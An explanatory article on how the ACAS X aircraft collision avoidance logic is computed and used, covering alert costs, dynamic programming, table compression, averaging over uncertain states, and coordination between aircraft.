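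Kochenderfer and colleagues also tried several versions of the older approach, which alerts at a fixed probability of conflict. For their plots they set the threshold at 0.01, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The one-step rule suggests that no single threshold suits every situation. With the invented costs, an alert early enough to remove 80% of the risk is worth issuing at a probability of 0.0125, but a late alert that removes only 20% is not worth issuing below 0.05.

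The one-step rule alerts too readily because it treats the decision as "now or never". Under the Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², two level aircraft 500 ft apart vertically have roughly a 9% chance of an NMAC when they are 30 seconds from losing horizontal separation. That is far above the 0.0125 threshold, so the rule triggers an alert. But if both aircraft stay level, the chance falls to about 3% at 20 seconds and about 0.25% at 15 seconds, so a system that can wait will not usually need to alert.

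The full logic, which can wait, compares costs in the same way. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give the numbers for one simulated head-on encounter, at the moment the logic first alerted:

| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Descend | 0.012 |
| No advisory yet | 0.013 |
| Climb | 0.020 |

The alert cost was 0.01, so it accounts for most of the 0.012. The remaining 0.002 covers the NMAC risk and any later strengthening or reversal, less the expected rewards. The figure for descending was only 0.001 lower than the figure for "no advisory". A higher alert cost would have raised both figures, because the system would probably have had to alert a few seconds later anyway. It is therefore hard to tell from these numbers alone how much higher the alert cost could have gone before the logic waited.

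### The trade-off between alerts and risk

Engineers can see the effect of the alert cost by recomputing the logic for many cost values and simulating each version. Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for the simple 2010 problem, with costs from 0 to 1 and 10,000 encounters for each value. They plotted the share of encounters that ended without a conflict against the share in which the system alerted.

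The ends of the curve follow from the one-step rule. When the alert cost equals the NMAC cost, an alert would have to lower the NMAC probability by more than 1, which is impossible, so the system never alerts. The researchers had deliberately generated dangerous encounters, and about 80% of them ended without a conflict at this setting, the same as with no system. When the alert cost is zero, any reduction in risk justifies an alert. The system then prevented conflicts in up to 99% of encounters but alerted far too often. Every useful setting lies between these two. The researchers also drew the curve for three levels of random vertical acceleration, and the trade-off got worse as the aircraft became less predictable.

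The curve has a useful property. For a given alert cost λ, the optimized logic has the lowest possible value of

$$\text{NMAC rate} + \lambda \times \text{alert rate}$$

Each logic on the computed curve has the lowest expected cost for its settings, so no other logic can have the same alert rate with fewer NMACs, or the same NMAC rate with fewer alerts. This holds provided that encounters follow the model, the grid is fine enough and only NMACs and alerts carry a cost. If strengthenings and reversals also carry costs, the logic may accept a few more alerts or NMACs to avoid them.

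The 2011 report repeats the exercise with horizontal motion. At an alert cost of 0.001, the computed logic alerted in 54% of a million simulated encounters, with two NMACs, while TCAS alerted in 99%, with 101 NMACs. But these encounters came from the same kind of model that the researchers used in the optimization, which favours the computed logic.

For a harder test, the researchers ran a more cautious version of the logic in the encounters based on radar data. At each step of the computation, they calculated the expected cost using three standard deviations for the random accelerations (4, 6 and 8 ft/s²) and used the highest.

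| Logic | Alert cost | Encounters with an RA | NMACs per 1,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS 7.1 | none | 92.9% | 11.3 |
| Cautious version | 0.01 | 96.3% | 0.3 |
| Cautious version | 0.1 | 83.1% | 2.9 |

Raising the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1 removed about 132 alerts per 1,000 encounters and added about 2.6 NMACs, or roughly one NMAC for every 50 alerts removed. At a cost of 0.01, an alert is worth issuing if at least one in 100 like it prevents an NMAC, and at 0.1, if at least one in 10 does. The alerts removed by the increase should therefore be those that prevent an NMAC between one time in 100 and one time in 10, and the measured rate falls within that range. The agreement could have been worse, because the test encounters didn't follow the model used in the optimization and the logic also balanced other costs.

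Even at the higher alert cost, the computed logic had about a quarter as many NMACs as TCAS and alerted less often. The alert rates are a poor guide to ordinary flying, because nearly all of these encounters were close ones.

Engineers can also use such a curve to work backward from a desired result to an alert cost. Kochenderfer and colleagues suspected that people would find it hard to think in relative costs, so they proposed that designers start from the required level of safety and use the alert cost that achieves it. Designers who care more about the number of alerts can instead set a maximum alert rate and accept the best safety available at that rate.

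### What the costs stand for

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose their costs "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from keeping the alert cost low compared with the NMAC cost and the strengthening cost below the reversal cost. Nobody derived the alert cost from the worth of lives or the price of a disturbed flight, so a value of 0.01 does not mean that the researchers would accept one NMAC to avoid a hundred alerts. The alert cost was 0.1 for the plots in the 2010 report, and 0.01 and 0.001 in different parts of the 2011 report. According to Rosenkrans, Castle said that the engineers could "play with these relative weights" until the system behaved as they wanted.

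Most NMACs also end without a collision. For example, two aircraft that pass 400 ft apart at the same altitude have had an NMAC. Setting the ratio from a value for human life would therefore require an estimate of how often an NMAC becomes a collision.

The alert cost reflects safety as well as inconvenience. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos list three harms of excessive alerting: less efficient flights, collisions with a third aircraft, and pilots who stop complying. The last two are safety harms that the model cannot represent, because it includes only one intruder and assumes the pilot's chance of responding never changes. The alert cost therefore partly stands in for collisions that the model leaves out. For example, if each alert created a one in 10,000 chance of an NMAC with some other aircraft, the alert cost should be at least 0.0001 for that reason alone. The 2010 and 2011 reports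 contain no such estimate.

Engineers can also adjust the costs to compensate for mistakes in the model. Suppose they optimize the logic for pilots who always obey, with an alert cost of 0.01 and alerts that remove 80% of the risk. In the one-step case, the system alerts when the collision probability exceeds 0.0125. If only half of real pilots obey, the threshold should be 0.025, and the engineers will see too many alerts in their tests. Doubling the alert cost to 0.02 gives exactly the right threshold. The increase would correct for the faulty pilot model, but someone who saw only the new cost couldn't tell whether it was a correction or the engineers now considered an alert twice as undesirable.

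One could object that ACAS X has only moved the hand-tuning, because its engineers adjust costs until simulated encounters look right, as TCAS engineers did with thresholds. Castle's own account lends this some support. He compared changing the system's behaviour to turning three knobs on a radio, and one of the knobs is the model of how aircraft move. If engineers alter that model because they dislike the alerts it produces, it no longer purely describes how aircraft move.

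The designers reply that people and computers now each do what they are good at. In Castle's words, "Computers are quite good at optimizing, given a set of assumptions". Engineers decide which encounters matter and whether the system responded as they wanted. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos add that it is much easier to specify measures of performance and build models of aircraft than to write rules that work in every encounter, because people are bad at reasoning about the many unlikely sequences of events that can lead to a collision.

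Side effects are easier to handle with costs than with TCAS's rules. In TCAS, a lower altitude threshold can weaken the response to a sudden dive, and somebody has to discover this and write another rule. With costs, engineers could add a cost for alerting when both aircraft are level and more than 500 ft apart, as Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest. The state already includes the relative altitude and both vertical rates, so the table would not grow, and the research version took less than two minutes to recompute. The new table would also contain the lowest-cost response to a sudden dive under the new costs. The added cost would probably still cause some additional NMACs, but engineers could measure the increase and decide whether to accept it.

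Setting the costs still takes judgement. The list had grown beyond the five costs of 2011 by 2013, and the additions that Asmar and Kochenderfer mention came from people who looked at the system's behaviour and wanted something different, much as the revisions to TCAS did. Some costs are also left out of the optimization. A cost that depends on height above the ground, for example, would need another state variable and a much larger table. The designers therefore apply some costs in flight, after the optimization is finished, and the proof that no other logic can do better does not cover them.

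## Computing the table backwards from the moment of collision

Once the model and the costs are set, a computer can calculate the logic table. The cost of an advisory depends on what the system does in the following seconds, and those decisions depend on later ones. Dynamic programming therefore starts at the end of the encounter, when no decisions remain, and works backwards.

At tau = 0, the cost of each state is already fixed: 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The computer then moves back one second. For each state and each advisory, it adds the immediate cost to the average cost of the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities. The lowest total becomes the cost of that state. The computer can then move back to two seconds, and so on out to about 40. With k seconds left, the calculation is

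$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')$$

$$J_k(s) = \min_a J_k(s,a)$$

The first line gives the expected cost of issuing advisory a now and making the best choice every second afterwards. The second line picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The logic table stores the values from the first line, so it holds a cost for every advisory, not just the name of the best one. This takes more storage, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that a real aircraft is usually between grid points. The system can then average the costs at neighbouring points, which it couldn't do with advisories such as "climb" and "descend".

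The method is fast because each step needs only the costs from the step computed just before it. If an aircraft can move in three ways each second, it can follow 3⁴⁰ paths in 40 seconds, or about 12 billion billion. For a grid of 21 altitudes and three choices of advisory, the backward calculation covers them all with about 7,600 multiplications. The full problem has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, according to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues.

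A similar backward calculation gives D_k, the probability that the aircraft lose horizontal separation in exactly k seconds. D₀ is 1 for horizontal states within 500 ft and 0 for all others. For a state outside 500 ft, D_k is the average of D_{k−1} over the possible next states. This calculation doesn't minimize over advisories, because the model assumes that they don't affect horizontal motion.

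### A worked example

Suppose the ownship's height above the intruder, h, is always a whole number of steps, and an NMAC occurs if h = 0 at the end, at a cost of 1. With no advisory, h changes each second by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A climb advisory changes it by 0, +1 or +2 with the same probabilities, and a descend advisory by 0, −1 or −2. Each second under an advisory costs 0.1. The pilot responds at once, and the system can start, stop or reverse an advisory every second at no extra cost.

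With one second left and h = 0, doing nothing leaves the aircraft at the same altitude half the time, so its expected cost is 0.5. A climb costs 0.1 for the advisory and leaves a 0.25 chance of an NMAC, for an expected cost of 0.35. A descent has the same expected cost, so the designers need a rule for ties. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use a fixed order and suggest putting milder advisories first. At h = 1, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.25, while a climb rules out an NMAC and costs 0.1 for the advisory.

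With two seconds left, the computer uses these results in place of the final costs. At h = 0, the two choices are:

- no advisory: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.225
- climb: 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2375

It is cheaper to wait. At h = 1, the result is the opposite:

- no advisory: 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.1375
- climb: 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.125

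| Seconds left | h | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | No advisory |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | No advisory |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1375 | 0.125 | 0.325 | Climb |
| 2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.2375 | No advisory |

The system waits when the aircraft are level with each other (h = 0) but alerts when they are one step apart (h = 1) because alerting at once adds more advisory time at h = 0. An immediate climb reduces the NMAC probability by 0.0625 in both cases, from 0.125 to 0.0625 at h = 0 and from 0.0625 to zero at h = 1. At h = 0, a system that waits will always have to alert a second later, so the expected advisory time is one second. If it alerts at once, it has a 75% chance of needing another advisory, so the expected time rises by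 0.75 seconds to 1.75. At h = 1, alerting at once adds only half a second, because the climb usually makes another advisory unnecessary.

At h = 0, alerting at once adds 0.75 seconds of advisory and removes 0.0625 of risk, so it has the lower total cost when a second of advisory costs less than 0.0625 / 0.75 = 1/12, or about 0.083. At a cost of 0.08 per second, for example, the total is 0.205 for waiting and 0.2025 for climbing, so the system alerts at once. At h = 1, the threshold is 0.0625 / 0.5 = 1/8. When a second of advisory costs between 1/12 and 1/8, the system therefore waits if the aircraft are level with each other and alerts if they are one step apart.

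Waiting is useful because the system can still alert later. If it had to choose between two seconds of climb and no advisory, doing nothing at h = 0 would cost 0.375 and climbing would cost 0.2625, so it would alert. The chance to decide again after one second lowers the cost of doing nothing from 0.375 to 0.225. During that second, h has a 50% chance of changing, and if it does, its new value shows which direction leads away from the intruder.

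The computer can take the example back one more second, at an advisory cost of 0.1:

| h | 3 seconds left | 2 seconds left | 1 second left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | Wait | Climb | Climb |
| 0 | Wait | Wait | Climb or descend |
| −1 | Wait | Descend | Descend |
| −2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The alerts in the table form a block with a notch in its early side at h = 0. Lowering the cost of an advisory moves the notch earlier but does not remove it. At a cost of 0.04, the system alerts at all three middle heights with two seconds left. With three seconds left, it alerts one step above or below the intruder but waits at h = 0.

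### Reading the published plots

People cannot check a table of millions of costs by reading it, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos published plots of the lowest-cost advisory. Each plot has time left on one axis and relative altitude on the other, with the vertical rates and previous advisory held fixed. Their grid has 10,143 combinations of those fixed values, so a few plots show very little of the table, but their patterns are informative.

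When both aircraft are level and no advisory is active, the plot has the same notch as the small example. If the intruder is close to the ownship's altitude, the system waits to see whether the intruder will end up above or below. The full model also assigns a cost to reversing a wrong first choice, which is a further reason to wait. The 2012 article says that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, and that TCAS has no delay of this kind. TCAS does have a narrower rule, described in a 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues, under which it may delay declaring a threat if that is likely to avoid an RA that crosses the intruder's altitude.

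One simulated encounter shows how choosing a direction early can go wrong. TCAS issued a climb advisory 4 seconds into the encounter, when the ownship was 324 ft above a climbing intruder. Ten seconds later the gap was only 141 ft, and TCAS reversed to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart, which is an NMAC. The computed logic did not alert until 15 seconds, when it issued a descent. It strengthened the descent at 23 seconds and achieved 396 ft of separation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose this encounter as an illustration, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with their million simulated head-on encounters, in which TCAS reversed much more often than the computed logic.

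Because the model assumes a fixed 5-second response delay, the plots show no first alerts in the last 5 seconds, even when the aircraft are at the same altitude. The 2010 report calls this striking, since intuition suggests that an alert matters most then. If the pilot in the small example took one second to respond, a climb advisory with one second left at h = 0 would cost 0.6, while doing nothing would cost 0.5.

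If the model assumes that some pilots may respond at once, the alerts in the plot extend closer to the moment of collision. The benefit is limited because an aircraft accelerating at a quarter of gravity moves about 64 ft in 4 seconds but only 4 ft in one second. Katz and colleagues describe the remaining gap in the alerts as a region where neither a climb nor a descent is enough to avoid the collision.

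Another plot shows an ownship climbing at 1,500 ft/min towards a level intruder. If the ownship is 200 ft below the intruder with 20 seconds left, the lowest-cost advisory is to descend. With less time left, there are states in which the system advises a climb even though the intruder is above.

For example, suppose the ownship is 100 ft below the intruder with 10 seconds left. If it keeps climbing, it gains 250 ft and passes 150 ft above the intruder. If the system tells the pilot to descend, the ownship gains 125 ft during the response delay and about 25 ft more while the pilot reverses the climb, so it ends about 50 ft above the intruder, which is an NMAC. With a climb advisory, the pilot maintains a rate that already leads to safety, and the system can still call for a steeper climb later.

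In another plot, the vertical rates are the same, but the system issued a descent advisory 2 seconds earlier and the pilot will respond in 3 seconds. Depending on the state, the system continues the descent, strengthens it to 2,500 ft/min, reverses it to a climb or cancels it. The computer had already compared these options at every state, so the designers wrote no separate rules for the changes.

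### Errors from the grid

The small example uses whole steps of altitude, but real aircraft can be at any height. The 2011 grid has altitude steps of 100 ft. When a state falls between grid points, dividing its probability among the neighbouring points keeps the average correct but spreads out the prediction.

Suppose the altitude difference changes steadily by 250 ft/min, about 4 ft per second. The grid's altitude step is 100 ft, so the computer treats each second as a 4% chance of a 100 ft change and a 96% chance of no change. After 30 seconds, the average change is correct at 125 ft, but the standard deviation is about 110 ft, although the true change has no spread. After 10 seconds, the standard deviation is about 63 ft, slightly more than the model's random accelerations produce in that time. After 30 seconds, the random accelerations produce much more spread than the grid does, so the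 grid's error matters most near the end of the encounter. Halving the altitude step would reduce the grid's spread by only about 30%.

The grid is also coarse within the NMAC zone, which extends 100 ft above and below the intruder but contains only one grid altitude, h = 0. Between grid points, the final cost falls linearly from 1 at 0 ft to 0 at 100 ft, so two aircraft 50 ft apart count as half an NMAC. Averaged over the zone, the cost is half what it should be. When the predicted altitudes are widely spread, this has nearly the same effect as halving the cost of an NMAC or doubling the other costs.

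The grid also ends at 2,500 ft/min, whereas the TCAS projections allow for an ownship already climbing at up to 4,400 ft/min. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say the limit is easy to raise if designers accept a larger table.

These errors affect the logic but not the test of it, because the simulated aircraft in the head-on encounters moved continuously. The computed logic had 3 NMACs in a million encounters, compared with 169 for TCAS, so a coarse grid was enough to beat TCAS under the model's own assumptions. The comparison doesn't show how much better a finer grid would have done.

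According to the 2010 report, accuracy also depends on the interpolation method and on how the computer samples the random accelerations. With five sample combinations and five state variables, each choice in each state leads to at most 5 × 2⁵ = 160 grid points, and this maximum doubles with each added variable. Simplex interpolation, a coarser scheme, uses one more grid point than there are variables, so the computation grows much more slowly.

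### Computing time and table size

In the 2011 grid, each of the 8.7 million points has three or four permitted choices, so the table holds about 35 million costs. At 8 bytes each, they take up the 263 MB that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report. A single processor core computed them in less than a minute.

| Logic | Grid points | Computing time | Table size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 demonstration | 2.14 million | seconds | |
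| 2011 research version, vertical | 8.7 million | under 1 minute | 263 MB |
| Version in the 2012 article, vertical | up to 10 million | about 10 minutes | about 300 MB |
| ACAS Xu turn advisories, as first computed | | | hundreds of GB |
| ACAS Xu turn advisories, thinned | 120 million | | over 2 GB |

The grid grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2011 because the designers doubled the time horizon from 20 to 40 seconds and allowed the system to strengthen and reverse its advisories. The 2012 table is only slightly larger than the 2011 one but took about ten times as long to compute, perhaps because its model of pilot response gives more possible next states. The designers note that the approach would not have been feasible when engineers first developed TCAS.

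Halving the step sizes of all three vertical variables in the 2011 grid would multiply the number of points by about 7.4 and produce a table of nearly 2 GB. Adding a second intruder to the original grid, with its own altitude, vertical rate and tau, would multiply the number of points by about 18,000. The table therefore covers one intruder at a time.

The designers also considered computing the best advisory in flight, which would need only the states that the aircraft can reach from its current position. In the 2010 problem, those states made up 39% of the grid on average. Skipping choices that could not have the lowest cost reduced the share to 22%. The reduction was modest, and the aircraft would have had to repeat the calculation during the encounter, whereas with a stored table nearly all the computation happens on the ground.

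The version for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needs a much larger table because it also advises turns. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its seven state variables: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The system can advise a left or right turn at one of two rates, or issue no advisory. Dynamic programming on this grid produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the costs varied smoothly, which Julian and colleagues report had only a minor effect on the decisions. Between the remaining points the system can use the nearest stored value, which gives plots of its advisories jagged edges.

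### Storing repeated values once

Many of the numbers in a table are the same. In the small example with two seconds left, every state at least four steps from the intruder has a cost of 0 for no advisory and 0.1 for either manoeuvre. If the grid runs from −10 to 10, this covers 14 of its 21 heights, so the table can store those three costs once, along with a note of which heights use them. The costs at each negative height are also the costs at the matching positive height with climb and descend swapped. Five sets of three costs are therefore enough for all 21 heights.

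Kochenderfer and Monath (2013), in *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to run such solutions on less capable computers. Their method, block compression, took advantage of repetition in an early version of the airliner table. They also found that they could store each cost in 2 bytes, a quarter of the space each cost took in the 2011 table, with no appreciable loss of performance. At that precision, numbers near 0.012 are less than 0.00001 apart, so the expected costs in the encounter described earlier, 0.012 for a descent and 0.013 for no advisory, would remain distinct.

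Block compression was enough for the airliner tables but not for ACAS Xu, so Julian and colleagues developed a method they call origami. They split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisories. From each table they subtracted the lowest costs over all values of tau and stored those costs separately. Many of the resulting tables were nearly identical, some only after swapping left and right. The method keeps one table from each group that matches within a set tolerance.

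They tested the result in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters:

| Tolerance | Tables kept | Size | States where the best advisory changed | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinned table, uncompressed | 25 | over 2 GB | | 15.5 | 55.5% |
| 0.0003 | 15 | 813 MB | 0.34% | 15.5 | 55.5% |
| 0.002 | 8 | 493 MB | 0.36% | 15.5 | 55.6% |
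| 0.003 | 7 | 447 MB | 5.98% | 13.0 | 65.3% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 173 MB | 11.61% | 15.5 | 62.6% |

Up to a tolerance of 0.002, the method reduced the table to less than a quarter of its size with almost no effect on the results. The next larger tolerance saved only another 46 MB, but it changed the best advisory in about 6% of states and raised the alert rate by almost ten percentage points. NMACs fell only because the system alerted more often, a trade-off the designers had not chosen through the costs. With a single table, the system alerted more often than the original and prevented no more NMACs.

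Looking up a cost in the compressed table takes about 30% longer. Julian and colleagues compared the compressed table only with the thinned one, so their test doesn't measure what thinning lost. They also trained a neural network to reproduce the costs in a few megabytes, though certifying such a network raises further difficulties.

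## Reading the table in flight

The logic table gives costs for exact states, but the exact state is never known in flight. Some transponders report altitude only in steps of 100 ft, so an intruder climbing at 500 ft/min appears level for the 12 seconds it takes to cross one step. Measurements of direction are worse, and Katz and colleagues note that the errors persist from one reading to the next, so averaging a few readings helps little. TCAS uses a single best estimate of the intruder's position and motion, while ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and looks up the costs for all of them.

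### One second of operation

ACAS X repeats these steps every second:

1. The sensors measure the intruder's distance, direction and altitude. If the intruder broadcasts its satellite position (a service called ADS-B), the system can use that too, after checking it with a radio query.
2. The tracker combines the new measurements with earlier ones. It produces weighted samples, which are possible positions and velocities with a probability for each.
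3. The threat logic converts the samples into the table's five variables.
4. The system reads the cost of each advisory for each sample and averages the costs, weighted by the samples' probabilities.
5. It adds online costs for matters that the table leaves out, such as height above the ground.
6. It combines the costs for all intruders, takes account of messages from other aircraft, and sends the cheapest advisory to the display.

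In the 2011 research version, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos needed less than a millisecond on one processor for each decision.

Most samples fall between grid points. If a sample puts the intruder 130 ft above the ownship and the grid has points at 100 and 200 ft, the system adds 70% of the cost at 100 ft to 30% of the cost at 200 ft. With costs of 0.20 and 0.10, the result is 0.17. The two vertical rates usually fall between grid points as well, so the average covers eight points.

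The system also needs a probability that the pilot is following an RA. It can't observe this directly, so it infers it from the ownship's movement. Under the random-delay model described earlier, 52% of pilots have responded 3 seconds after a first RA. Suppose the measured vertical rate is four times as likely if the pilot has not responded. The probability of a response then falls to 0.52 / (0.52 + 4 × 0.48), or about 21%, and the system gives most of the weight to the table's costs for a pilot who is not responding. TCAS version 7.0 had no such estimate at Überlingen, where it kept projecting a climb for a crew that was descending.

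### Averaging over the possible states

Engineers call the averaging method QMDP, after Q, the usual symbol for the value of an action in a given state. If the samples are s₁, s₂ and so on, with probabilities b₁, b₂ and so on, the cost of advisory a is

$$J(b,a) = \sum_i b_i\,J(s_i,a)$$

Take an invented case with two possible states, one with the intruder above the ownship and one with it below:

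| Advisory | Intruder above | Intruder below | Average, 60% above | Average, 70% above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advisory | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Climb | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.408 | 0.456 |
| Descend | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.312 | 0.264 |

If the intruder's position were certain, the system would alert in either state. At 60/40 it waits, because a descent has a 40% chance of being wrong and its average cost of 0.312 is higher than the 0.30 cost of waiting. At 70/30 the average cost of a descent falls to 0.264, so the system orders one. The switch from waiting to descending comes at 62.5%. A system that acted only on the most likely state would order a descent at 51%, at an average cost of about 0.355.

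A known weakness of QMDP is that it assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the present step. The table's costs are calculated as if the system had the exact state at every later second. The 0.30 for "no advisory" therefore assumes that one second from now the system will have enough information to choose correctly between climbing and descending.

Suppose instead that the next measurement doesn't help, and that a descent ordered one second later costs 0.30 if the intruder is above and 0.80 if it is below. Waiting and then ordering that descent at 60/40 has an expected cost of 0.50. Descending at once looks better at 0.312, though that figure is also too low because QMDP assumes a prompt reversal if the descent proves wrong. QMDP can therefore wait too long when the uncertainty persists.

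For the same reason, QMDP never chooses an advisory for the information it would provide. This probably matters little here, because radio replies keep arriving whatever the pilot does.

The alternative is to include the uncertainty in the planning. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is much harder to solve because the best action depends on the whole set of probabilities. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues report that existing discrete-state methods could not handle the number of variables in collision avoidance, so they solved several models with continuous states. ACAS X uses QMDP, which needs only the ordinary table.

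Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found that modelling sensor noise explicitly improved the logic's performance with realistic sensors, though this doesn't show how much performance QMDP loses compared with a full solution.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) tested the airliner version with sensor errors and varying pilot responses, running each random simulation 10,000 times. ACAS Xa generally had a lower probability of an NMAC than TCAS, but it was more sensitive to how often and how quickly pilots respond to the first RA, and to altimeter bias. Halving the share of pilots who respond, doubling their delay, or doubling the altimeter bias each roughly doubled its NMAC probability.

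QMDP assumes that the next measurement will resolve any uncertainty about the state, but an altimeter bias can last for the whole encounter. This may explain part of the sensitivity, but van Beek's test did not isolate the cause. The test also used constructed encounters rather than samples of real traffic, so its results give little information about how often NMACs would happen in service.

### Costs added in flight

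Costs that depend on anything outside the table's five variables, such as the ownship's height, have to be added after the system has read the table. Rosenkrans reports, for example, that the system issues no RAs below a certain height. Asmar and Kochenderfer list the values in a 2013 research version, including these:

| What the cost applies to | When | Online cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any RA | Below about 1,000 ft | Infinite |
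| Descent at 1,500 ft/min | Below about 1,100 ft | Infinite |
| Descent at 2,500 ft/min | Below about 1,550 ft | Infinite |
| Reversing or ending an RA | Within 10 seconds of issuing it | 0.05 |
| Any other change of RA | Within 10 seconds of issuing it | 0.025 |
| A new RA | Within 10 seconds of the end of the last one | 0.05 |
| Any RA | First 3 seconds of tracking an intruder | Infinite |

Each height limit has one value for descent and another for climb. RAs stop when the aircraft descends below 900 ft and resume when it climbs above 1,100 ft, which keeps them from switching on and off repeatedly near the boundary. TCAS has similar inhibits, which mattered in the 2025 collision over the Potomac River between an airliner and an army helicopter. Engineers can also use online costs to rule out manoeuvres that a particular aircraft type can't fly.

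An infinite cost prohibits an action. In the 70/30 example, suppose the ownship has come down to 950 ft. The 1,500 ft/min descent now has infinite cost. Of the remaining choices, "no advisory" costs 0.30 and a climb costs 0.456, so the system issues no advisory.

With a finite added cost, a reversal must reduce the risk of an NMAC by more before the system selects it. The table in this version already assigns a cost of 0.008 to a reversal, so a reversal within the first 10 seconds has a total cost of 0.058, equal to that of a 5.8% chance of an NMAC. After 10 seconds, the cost returns to 0.008.

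Online costs weaken the claim that the logic is optimal. Dynamic programming finds the lowest-cost policy for a model in which every advisory stays available, but near the ground some advisories are inhibited. For an aircraft descending through 1,050 ft, the table understates the cost of waiting because it assumes that a 1,500 ft/min descent will still be an option a few seconds later, when the inhibit will have removed it.

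The online costs are also rules that engineers wrote by hand to correct behaviour they disliked, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary. ACAS X has far fewer of these rules than TCAS, and their effects are easier to measure because most only add a number to a cost. But the optimality proof does not cover the combined logic, so only simulation can show that it is good.

### Coordinating with other aircraft

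Coordination depends entirely on online costs. The table assumes an intruder with no collision avoidance system, so it doesn't account for messages or for an intruder following its own RA. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried optimizing both aircraft's choices together, but simpler schemes did better.

ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS, so the two systems can work together. If the ownship selects a climb, it sends the intruder a "do not climb" message over the radio data link and repeats it every second until the RA ends. The intruder's system assigns infinite cost to every advisory that conflicts with the message and chooses the one with the lowest cost from the rest. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that there were no known coordination failures in TCAS operations.

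According to Katz and colleagues, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses a direction first and the other follows. In the TCAS arrangement that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the first aircraft to choose normally keeps its direction, and the address only breaks ties. The lower-address aircraft can still reverse, at an extra cost of 0.025, and the other must then reverse too.

They tested this arrangement in 500,000 simulated encounters, running each twice with the addresses swapped:

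| Systems on the two aircraft | Risk ratio | Encounters with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS X, no coordination | 0.049 | 28% |
| ACAS X, higher address must comply | 0.011 | 28% |
| ACAS X, first RAs must also be compatible | 0.0059 | 28% |
| ACAS X, all online costs | 0.0033 | 28% |
| TCAS 7.1 on both | 0.0088 | 53% |
| ACAS X (lower address) and TCAS | 0.0037 | 53% |
| TCAS (lower address) and ACAS X | 0.0029 | 53% |

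With only the basic rule, the optimized table had a higher risk ratio than TCAS. It did better than TCAS after the designers added costs to prevent particular failures. In one encounter, the aircraft with the higher address alerted first, and two seconds later the other chose the same direction. Three reversals followed, and the aircraft passed with 15 ft of vertical separation. When the designers made the second aircraft choose a direction compatible with the first one's, the separation was 340 ft.

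Another of these costs prevents the lower-address aircraft from reversing for 10 seconds after a conflicting message if the intruder is within 200 ft vertically. The tracker needs that time to detect that the intruder has begun to manoeuvre. The rule resembles the TCAS rule that would have blocked a reversal at Überlingen, but it expires.

The rule helps when both crews follow their RAs. When the higher-address crew ignores its RA, the risk ratio is 0.029 with the rule and 0.025 without it. TCAS did worse than either version, at 0.051. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that the full logic did best in every scenario, but their figures for this case contradict that.

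Slow pilot responses raised the risk ratio proportionally more for ACAS X than for TCAS. When one crew took two seconds longer than normal for each response, the ratio rose from 0.0033 to between 0.007 and 0.008 for ACAS X, and from 0.0088 to about 0.012 for TCAS. This agrees with van Beek's finding that ACAS Xa is safer but more sensitive to pilot delay.

### Several intruders

The table covers one intruder at a time, so with several nearby the system reads it once for each and then combines the costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer compare two ways of doing this, with the following invented costs:

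| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Worst case | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs across intruders favours a climb, which is perfect against intruder 2 but poor against intruder 1. ACAS X instead takes the worst cost for each advisory and picks the advisory whose worst cost is lowest, here the descent. Katz and colleagues call this rule max-min because they count benefits instead of costs. Adding would also delay the alert, because it would count the cost of alerting once for every intruder even though the pilot receives only one alert.

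Neither summing the costs for each intruder nor taking the highest of them can make the system alert earlier than it would against one of the intruders alone. If "no advisory" has the lowest cost against each intruder separately, it also has the lowest sum and the lowest maximum. This is a drawback when the ownship has to pass above or below a whole group and needs more time.

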